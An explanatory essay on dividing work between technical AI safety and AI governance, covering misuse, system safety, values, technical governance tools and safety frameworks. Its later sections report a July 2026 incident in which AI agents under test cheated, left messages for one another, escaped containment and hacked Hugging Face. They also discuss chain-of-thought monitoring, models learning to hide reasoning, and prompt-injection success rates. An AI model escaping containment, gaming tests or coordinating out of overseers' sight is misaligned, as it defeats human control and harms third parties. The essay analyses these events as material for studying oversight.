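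Dung and Mai judge that many of today's cheap techniques are closer to the second case. Training on human ratings of a model's answers fails under five of their seven conditions, and training on another AI's ratings fails under six. The shared weaknesses include models that pretend to be aligned and models that learn the wrong lesson from their training. Two costlier approaches share fewer of these problems. One is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. The other is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai think private laboratories' fear of falling behind makes them unlikely to pay for these approaches, and that publicly financed projects might be better able to.

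The analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is a partial exception in their results. It fails under only two of the seven conditions, and they describe it as low-cost. So a developer may sometimes be able to get protection that is both low-cost and varied.

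If some safety techniques tend to fail in the same circumstances, a law requiring developers to spend, say, 20% of their budgets on safety could achieve very little, because developers could spend all of that money on those techniques. The law would have to require different kinds of protection, and lawmakers would need safety researchers to tell them which kinds are different enough not to fail together.

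### Are good institutions enough?

Dafoe claims that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the four risks. If so, it isn't obvious why the world also needs technical safety research. The natural answer is that good institutions would make sure the research was done. They could pay for it, give developers time to use it, and stop anyone from releasing a system without it.

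This works only if enough money and time would produce a solution. In the easy and medium cases they would, by definition. In the hardest case, an institution might spend ten times the cost of development and still have no safe design. It could then prevent a catastrophe only by stopping everyone from building the system while the problem remained unsolved, and the world would go without the system's benefits. Institutions may therefore be able to avoid disaster even when they cannot obtain safe advanced AI. Dafoe writes of safely navigating "the transition to advanced AI systems", which sounds like the more demanding aim. If so, his claim assumes that the technical problem can be solved with the money and time institutions could provide.

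Institutions also need technical knowledge to know what to control. After the Second World War, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed international control of nuclear weapons. According to Dafoe's 2020 essay, the report would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Bush and Oppenheimer. He told Wiblin and Harris that it identified which parts of the nuclear process are dangerous in themselves and so would need to be controlled. AI is more difficult, he said, because a powerful system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. Technical knowledge wasn't enough to secure political agreement on nuclear control, though. The plan failed, and he largely blames Stalin and the Soviet Union.

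The other half of the claim is that, without the right institutions, perhaps only a "technical miracle" would be enough. For misalignment, a fairly modest miracle might suffice. If safety cost 1% of the development budget and made products work better, even careless companies might adopt it, and existing institutions could be adequate. But that would not stop a dictator with obedient weapons, or reassure two states that each fear a first strike. A technical miracle that dealt with all four risks would have to include much more than alignment. The claim that the right institutions are necessary is therefore easier to defend for the other three risks than for misalignment, where it depends on how expensive safety turns out to be.

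None of this means that funders should put more money into governance than into safety, because that depends on how much the next dollar would add in each field. Dafoe notes that the two kinds of work are sometimes substitutes. In the example of the six-month lead, the leader could act alone if technical research cut the cost of safety from 80% to 40%, or could accept the 80% cost if an agreement bound the rival. Either would be enough, so the better investment is whichever is more likely to succeed. At other times the two are complements, as when a technical method of verification makes an agreement possible.

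Technical safety research takes years, which is a good reason to fund it before the right institutions exist. If a government creates a well-financed safety agency in the middle of a crisis, the agency can't make up for ten years of research that nobody did. Expertise in governance also has to be built in advance. In 2020, Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research came from things other than its written answers, such as trained people, networks and credibility. He thought that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years in advance, was almost guaranteed to fail, but that people who had tried to write one would be better prepared.

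Dividing responsibility between the two fields is much harder to defend than keeping their concepts or communities separate. In the handbook chapter, Dafoe compares controlling AI with the old political problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties, which societies have never fully solved. He expects the two problems to "intertwine and compound" as AI becomes more capable and gives some of these groups more power. If a company's AI does exactly what its directors want, but no court or government can restrain the directors, the public is still in danger even though the safety team has met its specification.

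## What are the objections to separating them?

Several researchers object to treating technical AI safety and AI governance as separate fields. Some think engineers can't make an AI model safe without knowing how people will use it. Safety engineers say accidents come from organisations as much as from machines. Other critics think that aligning AI inevitably involves politics, or that neither field fully covers some of the largest risks. Each objection is stronger against some kinds of separation than others. For example, a critic could show that the fields should share responsibility for outcomes without showing that they should share concepts or a research community.

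### Safety depends on how people use a model

Suppose a scammer asks a chatbot for a friendly email that reminds an employee about a deadline and asks her to open the attached file. An honest manager might ask for the same email. The harm comes from the file, which the scammer never shows the chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing emails of this kind as an example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it, and that the model usually lacks this information. If both claims are true, developers can't prevent most misuse by training or testing the model alone. When scammers and honest users send identical requests, the model can't refuse one group more often than the other. A developer that trains it to refuse 90% of such requests will stop 90% of both the phishing emails and the legitimate ones.

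Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about more serious harms. A would-be bioterrorist can already find information about pathogens on the internet. The hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the cells and spreading the result, and most of the questions along the way are ordinary ones about synthetic biology. A propagandist could also use a model that never stated a falsehood, by asking it for accurate news summaries and adding misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content had 50 times the effect of false content.

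They would put most defences where attackers use the model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also think companies can catch misuse more easily by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request as it arrives. Suppose scammers are 10% more likely than honest users to send each of an account's queries. One query raises the odds that the account belongs to a scammer by only 10%, but a hundred independent ones multiply those odds by about 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰).

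This is a serious objection to separating responsibility, because if the safety team is responsible only for the model, and the model passes every test, nobody is responsible for the phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make liability simple, since a company would pay only when its model broke a safety guarantee. Without that assumption, they say, the question of who is responsible becomes "extremely messy".

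The objection is much weaker against the conceptual distinction. Engineers also build email scanners, so defences outside the model are still technical work. Governance researchers would still have their own questions, such as who should pay for the scanners and whether companies that host models should have to report misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and say developers should train models to refuse to make it. A blanket refusal can also be justified when it blocks some acceptable content. Many developers block all nude images, for example, because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between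 them takes case-by-case judgement. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to other failures. The argument is probably weakest for the misalignment risk in Dafoe's agenda. A system that tended to deceive its overseers and resist shutdown would have that tendency in every use, although the harm it could cause would still depend on what people connected it to.

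McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, offer useful terms for this difference in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Safety work is "downstream" when engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. "Upstream" work deals with concerns that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make bombs. Narayanan and Kapoor might dispute the bomb example, for the same reason they doubt the alarm about pathogens. But as long as some dangers are present wherever a model is used, it makes sense for some researchers to specialise in them.

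### Accidents come from whole systems

System safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software-based systems for decades, tries to identify and control hazards before they cause accidents. Its practitioners count operators, managers and procedures as parts of the system. They argue that accidents often come from interactions between parts, even when each part works as intended, and that nobody can find these interactions by examining each part alone. By this argument, a field that studied only AI models could never show that an AI system was safe.

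In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a short paper first written for a 2020 workshop, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared real failures with a well-known list of technical safety problems. The list, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, sorts accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. Raji and Dobbe found that its categories described part of what happened in each case but missed other important causes.

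In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software had failed to identify her, and the car's human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved on their drives but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe report that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

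In a fatal crash in Florida two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too heavily. Researchers on "safe interruptibility" try to preserve this kind of override. The Board also criticised the car for using the driver's handling of the steering wheel to check that the driver was paying attention.

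A calculation with invented numbers shows how better technology can make such a system more dangerous. Suppose a car misses an obstacle on one trip in 100, and its driver fails to notice one in 100 of those misses. The chance of a crash on any trip is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Engineers then improve the software so that it misses an obstacle on only one trip in 1,000. If drivers relax in response and fail to notice one miss in five, the chance of a crash becomes 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The software is ten times as reliable, but the risk of a crash has doubled, which testing the software alone would not reveal.

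*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be safe. Facial recognition that works perfectly can be very dangerous if the people using it want to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because crews can update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

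Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the argument most extensively in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry. Kroll and colleagues compare well-known disasters and identify six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn. The table gives their account of one case for each lesson.

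| Lesson | Disaster | What happened | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger* space shuttle | Engineers warned against launching in the cold, but managers launched anyway | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
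| Constant rush uses up safety margins | USS *Scorpion* | The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul, and later lost the submarine | Companies talk of a race and release products quickly |
| Staff hide or soften bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | A stress test showed that higher interest rates were a danger, and the bank changed its model's assumptions | Companies sideline research on harms |
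| Safe parts don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Operators said they had followed procedure, and investigators found no specific part that had failed | Filters and model tests stand in for oversight of the whole system |
| Operators take the blame | Air France 447 | Investigators blamed the pilots for a problem that lay between them and the automation | Companies make a "human in the loop" responsible |

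Kroll and colleagues say that someone usually knew about the danger before such disasters and the organisation failed to act, though people often mistake them for freak accidents. They conclude that a technical test protects people only if somebody has the authority to act on a bad result. They ask what use a security audit is when a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. They also object to letting technical experts alone decide how society should deal with the harms of their inventions. Their argument therefore challenges both separating responsibility and letting the research communities work in isolation.

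Dobbe sees the same problem in how the European Union drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The organisers gave technical and non-technical questions to different working groups, and the draft code kept that division. In his view, safety depends on how the technical and social parts affect each other, so it isn't enough for each group to do its own part well.

The comparison of disasters shows that poor management can turn a known fault into a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Kroll and colleagues mostly chose cases that had ended badly. Plenty of organisations rush their work and dislike bad news without causing any deaths. To estimate how much each habit adds to the risk, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that did and did not have accidents. The paper also notes that a lack of accidents doesn't prove a system is safe.

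It is also uncertain how well system safety methods will work for AI. Kroll and colleagues favour one called STAMP, in which analysts map who controls what, what feedback each controller receives, and how the system could reach a dangerous state. They acknowledge that STAMP may need changes, because an AI model learns much of its behaviour from data instead of following a written specification. They also warn that people might mistake passing a STAMP analysis for proof of safety.

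Research on components is still worthwhile despite these objections. Kroll and colleagues call component tests necessary, though not sufficient, and the history behind their title illustrates why. Before Nader's book, car makers blamed crashes on drivers and roads rather than the cars. The seatbelt, an improvement to a component, turned out to be part of the answer. A safety programme that covered only organisations would make the same mistake of ignoring the components.

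Site reliability engineering, a practice at large internet companies, shows how specialists can keep separate skills and still share responsibility. A company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If it wants a service to work 99.9% of the time, it can accept about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When engineers have used up this "error budget", they can delay new features. Engineers measure the downtime, but the rule works only because senior managers have agreed to respect it. Kroll and colleagues note that managers can usually override the rule, though doing so has drawbacks. They also note that this practice accepts some failure, while safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses altogether.

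The paper is least convincing on future AI. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical inventions, especially when those questions distract from systems already in use. But the extreme risks Dafoe describes have no accident record, and anyone who waits for an accident may act too late. The paper itself criticises organisations for ignoring warnings until a disaster proves the warnings right. Its methods would be more useful for extreme risks if researchers applied them to AI laboratories before anything went badly wrong.

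### Alignment requires a choice of values

People disagree about what goals AI systems should pursue, and no experiment on a neural network can show whose goals should prevail. Choosing among those goals is therefore a political decision, and alignment researchers can't finish their work until somebody makes it. Unlike the other objections, this one challenges the conceptual distinction between the fields.

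*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. In their view, making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from people who use technology to pursue power and profit.

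Netflix released subscribers' records for a contest to improve its film recommendations, and some subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe use the case to criticise the habit of defining an accident as a departure from what the designer intended. Netflix wanted more accurate recommendations, and the harm to subscribers came from pursuing that goal. Subscribers could sue because American law gives video records unusually strong protection. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection.

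*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) extends the argument to countries. The paper defines technical alignment as a system's capacity to carry out its operator's intentions, and points out that a system can do this perfectly while making society more unequal. It then compares governments' priorities for AI: fundamental rights in the European Union, social stability and state security in China, and digital sovereignty and economic development in South Africa. A chatbot that satisfied regulators in one of these places might break the rules in another. The paper also claims that the public will trust AI only if regulation reflects values such as autonomy and solidarity. That is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test it.

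Alignment techniques often aren't neutral between goals. This weakens the natural reply that engineers can work out how to make a system follow a goal without deciding which goal it should follow. Dafoe's agenda, which treats values as a separate subject, allows for that division.

For example, developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer answer A and would each lose one unit of satisfaction if the chatbot gave answer B, while 40 strongly prefer B and would each lose three units if it gave A. A method that records only which answer each person prefers will favour A, by 60 to 40, but one that also records how strongly they prefer it will favour B, by 120 to 60. An engineer who chooses between these methods is taking a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether a majority should outweigh a minority who care more. The choice of raters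 matters too, since a different hundred people might have different preferences.

Making a system follow a goal is still distinct from choosing the goal, but engineers can't leave all the political questions to others. They can at least say which choices their methods involve and let other people change those choices. It is much less clear who those people should be. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, in an account of a workshop Lazar co-organised, notes that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups. It also asks how the public could stay involved with the rules that guide a model's training, as citizens do with their constitutions through lawsuits and civil disobedience.

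Disagreement about values matters less for the most extreme risks. Europeans, Chinese and South Africans want different things from AI, but hardly any of them want it to cause human extinction. Alignment researchers can make a lot of progress on preventing extinction without settling whether fairness is more important than efficiency. Political disagreement matters again when people have to decide how much of AI's benefit to give up for a small reduction in the risk.

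### Risks that nobody intends

If safety researchers study only accidents and governance researchers study only misuse, both may miss other risks. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse happens when someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that some risks don't fit neatly into either category, including the danger that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence. They add a third perspective, structure, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people are in. For instance, AI might create a new conflict between safety and performance, or convince competitors that the winner will take everything.

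Dafoe's own agenda shows how awkward the boundary is. He placed systemic risk, as he then called structural risk, under AI safety, although many of the remedies would be treaties, laws or agreements between companies. This is consistent with his claim that safety and governance are exclusive categories, because that claim was about kinds of work, and the same risk can require both kinds. For example, engineers might design a sensor that detects forbidden weapons while diplomats negotiate the treaty that lets inspectors install it. The objection shows that nobody should assign whole risks to one field, which again counts more against dividing responsibility between the fields than against keeping the concepts separate.

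The three categories also overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, says structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that this category would have vague boundaries. Negligence is also hard to classify. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggests that it belongs somewhere between accident and misuse.

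In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that when a product goes wrong, people call it an accident and still blame the manufacturer, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX. He worries that "structural" suggests no particular person or company was at fault. That could be a convenient excuse. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. Commercial pressure helps explain this decision, but Boeing's managers still made it. A government that wants fewer such crashes has good reason both to change the incentives and to punish the company.

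### How much should "safety" cover?

If separate fields leave gaps, one response is to make safety cover every harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends such a conception, which includes bias, misinformation and privacy as well as the alignment of advanced systems. People would then judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between topics. Politicians have also used the term broadly. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that US Vice President Kamala Harris called in November 2023 for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

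In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) argues against broadening the term. He compares AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He thinks the agency would do its main job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that disputes over diversity in AI-generated images could discredit work against bioweapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent researcher on extinction risk, told him that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects that should have different names.

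Nelson replied that AI safety had always been a broad subject, and that the British government had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. But the term's history doesn't settle how people should use it now. A definition that includes everything gives a laboratory little help in deciding what to work on next, and "judge each effort on its merits" is good advice but doesn't provide a way to rank the efforts.

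Albergotti's comparison is persuasive only if somebody else covers the harms that a technical safety team leaves out. The safety agency can concentrate on physical injuries because other parts of the American government deal with discrimination and pollution. If nobody covers the other harms from AI, a narrow remit may be efficient for the technical team but still leave the public unprotected.

Researchers can also narrow their subject honestly, as Dung and Mai do by telling readers that they leave out the sociotechnical side of safety. Dobbe describes a less careful case in the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. The report defines a "system" as one or more AI models with other components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the users. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Readers who accept these definitions could easily overlook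 remedies such as training users or banning a particular use.

A large 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues treats governance as part of alignment. In the terms that Dung and Mai take from this literature, "forward alignment" means making a system safe mainly through its training and design, while "backward alignment" means limiting the harm from imperfectly aligned systems, including through monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. Including governance makes it harder to forget that alignment techniques can fail. It also changes what solving alignment would mean, because success on the narrower definition would leave three of Dafoe's four risks in place, while success on the broad one would require the governance of AI to be working too.

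## Which work belongs to both fields?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and others, defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". For example, a government that wants to keep dangerous AI models off the market has to find out which models are dangerous. It may also need to examine models that companies keep private, and to confirm that the model it examined is the one on sale. Engineers can help with all of these tasks without making any model safer.

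Technical work of this kind can alert governments to a problem, as when progress in video generation suggests that convincing deepfakes are coming. It can also help officials compare policies or give them the means to enforce one. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, show why this work matters. Policymakers in several countries like the idea, but the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can remove or forge the marks with fairly simple methods. A law requiring watermarks today would therefore mostly affect people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

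### A grid of open problems

Reuel, Bucknall and their colleagues arrange the subject as a grid. The rows are six capacities, meaning things people must be able to do to govern AI. The columns are four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Two of the capacities, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, apply to all four targets. The table gives one open problem for each capacity.

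| Capacity | What it allows | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Making evaluations of models reliable |
| Access | Studying systems from outside the company | Letting outsiders examine training data without exposing private information |
| Verification | Checking developers' claims | Confirming what computation a group of chips has carried out |
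| Security | Protecting systems from theft and tampering | Preventing the theft of a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical requirements | Translating a policy goal into a standard that engineers can follow |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its uses are changing | Predicting future developments and their effects |

Some of these capacities conflict. Giving more outsiders access to a model makes it harder to protect from theft. Chips that reveal the secret training of a very large model might also let a government spy on people who use the same hardware for ordinary purposes. The group calls many of the tools speculative and says that solving every problem in the grid would still not solve AI governance. For instance, no tool can settle which countries should have a say in international decisions.

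### Does the exclusion of safety work hold?

*Open Problems* leaves out technical work that directly improves the safety, performance or robustness of AI systems, on the grounds that technical AI governance is useful as a means of governing, whereas safety and alignment research aims to improve the systems themselves. A footnote includes some of this work if it supports governance. The boundary therefore depends on a project's purpose, so two groups could run identical experiments and only one of them would be doing technical AI governance.

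Without some boundary of this sort, nearly every alignment project would count as governance, because governments would like all AI models to be safer.

Developers use evaluation results to change their models, though evaluations seem to fit the exclusion well because measuring a danger doesn't reduce it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not covered, so the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's alignment before restoring limited access. A regulator could use the same tests to decide whether to allow a release.

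If a developer trains a model until it passes a test, passing is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. A government may therefore want to reserve some tests for evaluation and never show them to developers. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

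The exclusion is much harder to defend for security. The grid includes models that resist harmful modification, the detection of attacks, and "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A model that withstands tampering is safer regardless of who funded the research. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse unlearning in open models by retraining them on fewer than 100 examples. The same experiment is useful to engineers, who have a fault to fix, and to lawmakers deciding whether companies may release a model openly, who have a reason not to count on unlearning.

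### How a test result becomes a rule

Most large developers have adopted safety frameworks, documents that state what they will test for and how they will act on the results. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes what the early frameworks had in common. Developers evaluate a model's full abilities and compare the results with thresholds. Above a threshold, they must add safeguards, and if these are inadequate, halt development or release. The companies also said they would explore oversight by boards or outside parties.

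OpenAI followed these steps in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which takes an estimated 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also tightened security for the environments where Astra worked. OpenAI said many Astra projects had to stay paused until they met the new standard.

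OpenAI acted because Astra "may" have had the ability. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models could help someone create a biological weapon. A rule that required proof of danger would have left all these models with weaker safeguards. Experiments cannot settle how much doubt should be enough to justify stronger safeguards, because the answer depends on how bad it would be if they were too weak or too strict.

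Thresholds also involve choices that look purely technical. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

This gives *p* ≈ 0.067. The same safeguard stops 93% of single attempts, 50% of attackers who try ten times and about 3% of those who try fifty times. A law that required safeguards to be "90% effective" would be easy or nearly impossible to meet, depending on the number of attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true figure for fifty attempts could be lower.

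The audit is the least developed step. One developer has proposed creating an industry of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, a government body might do the work faster and more independently. It also argues that the proposal's other obligations will have little force unless developers are liable for severe harm, and the proposal mentions liability only as a general principle.

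Some outside review already happens voluntarily. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let automated graders read some models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. This could teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the damage was limited, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. Redwood, an AI safety research group, offered other companies the same service, but an auditor with legal powers wouldn't have to wait for a company to ask.

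Lawmakers have started to turn these voluntary steps into duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released. It also covers some models in internal use, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight. It is therefore unclear how much of the framework applies to a model still being trained or tested.

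### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents under test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was chiefly responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had been involved.

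Training was one cause. During an earlier training run, agents had received rewards for increasingly elaborate cheating, which probably made them more likely to cheat later. OpenAI had also trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes this is why agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another. Containment also failed, because the software around the agents had flaws OpenAI didn't know about.

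The test itself made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Many had already found the correct answers by cheating but kept going because they assumed, in their reasoning, that the grader also checked how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so breaking into another company didn't improve their scores.

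Other causes were more organisational. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Their staff closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

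Two of the causes are difficult to sort. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation, knowing what had happened. But if the estimate is roughly right, the company had most of the technology it needed and hadn't decided to use it there. An engineer could call this a gap in monitoring, and a manager a failure to set priorities.

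OpenAI had also run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. But safety frameworks call for measuring a model's full abilities, and those protections would have hidden some of them. The attempt to follow good evaluation practice therefore contributed to the accident. This is probably the clearest example of why tests designed for governance need safety engineers too.

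| | Mainly technical | Mainly institutional | Hard to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Training that rewarded cheating; unknown flaws in containment | Warnings in May that did not lead to action | Monitors left off the tests; weaker safeguards during testing |
| Responses | Training agents to stop when a task is broken; stricter isolation; wider monitoring | Public reports; clearer authority to stop and restart runs; outside review | Deadlines for halting a run; safety cases |

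CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. That conclusion describes the engineering fairly but gives too little weight to the warnings in May.

### Deadlines, reviewers and safety cases

After the incident, OpenAI required staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Whether this is practical depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms and how many people are available to check them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks a million pieces of agent activity a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nearly all ten but also raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000 a day. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check,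 checking them all takes about 250 hours a day, or 32 people on eight-hour shifts. If engineers cut the rate of false alarms to 0.01%, four people would be enough.

A company with the worse monitor and only four people would have to pause its work constantly or dismiss alerts without checking them. Under commercial pressure, it might well dismiss them. A regulator that copied the 30-minute rule into law without asking about false alarms could encourage this.

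OpenAI (2026) also said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike on the intrusion and with METR and Redwood on the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The first warnings had come about six weeks before that period. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved during the attack, but relies largely on OpenAI to explain why nobody had stopped them earlier. To review a company's decisions, outsiders need access to emails and managers as well as to transcripts of AI agents.

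On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

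A threshold specifies what a developer should do after a particular test result, while a safety case requires the developer to connect many pieces of evidence and explain why together they are enough. For example, a developer might argue that an agent is unlikely to try to escape, that isolation would probably stop it if it did, and that monitors would catch it if isolation failed. A critic can then challenge each claim and ask whether one flaw could defeat all the protections at once, which separate test scores would not show.

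OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its most advanced models. The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring surprises that aviation and nuclear power don't face to the same degree.

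The procedure around the document is mostly institutional. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese summary of the guidelines, a member of another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and after a serious incident the company must publish its findings. The leader of a training run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

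These rules are sensible. The written dissent may be the best of them, because staff who want a run to continue are badly placed to find the flaws in their own case. The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. Otherwise a company could record no incidents while its models kept trying to escape. He doubts the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he thinks following it would be a great improvement.

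The guidelines also have a narrow scope. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November, the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions. OpenAI had also stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training.

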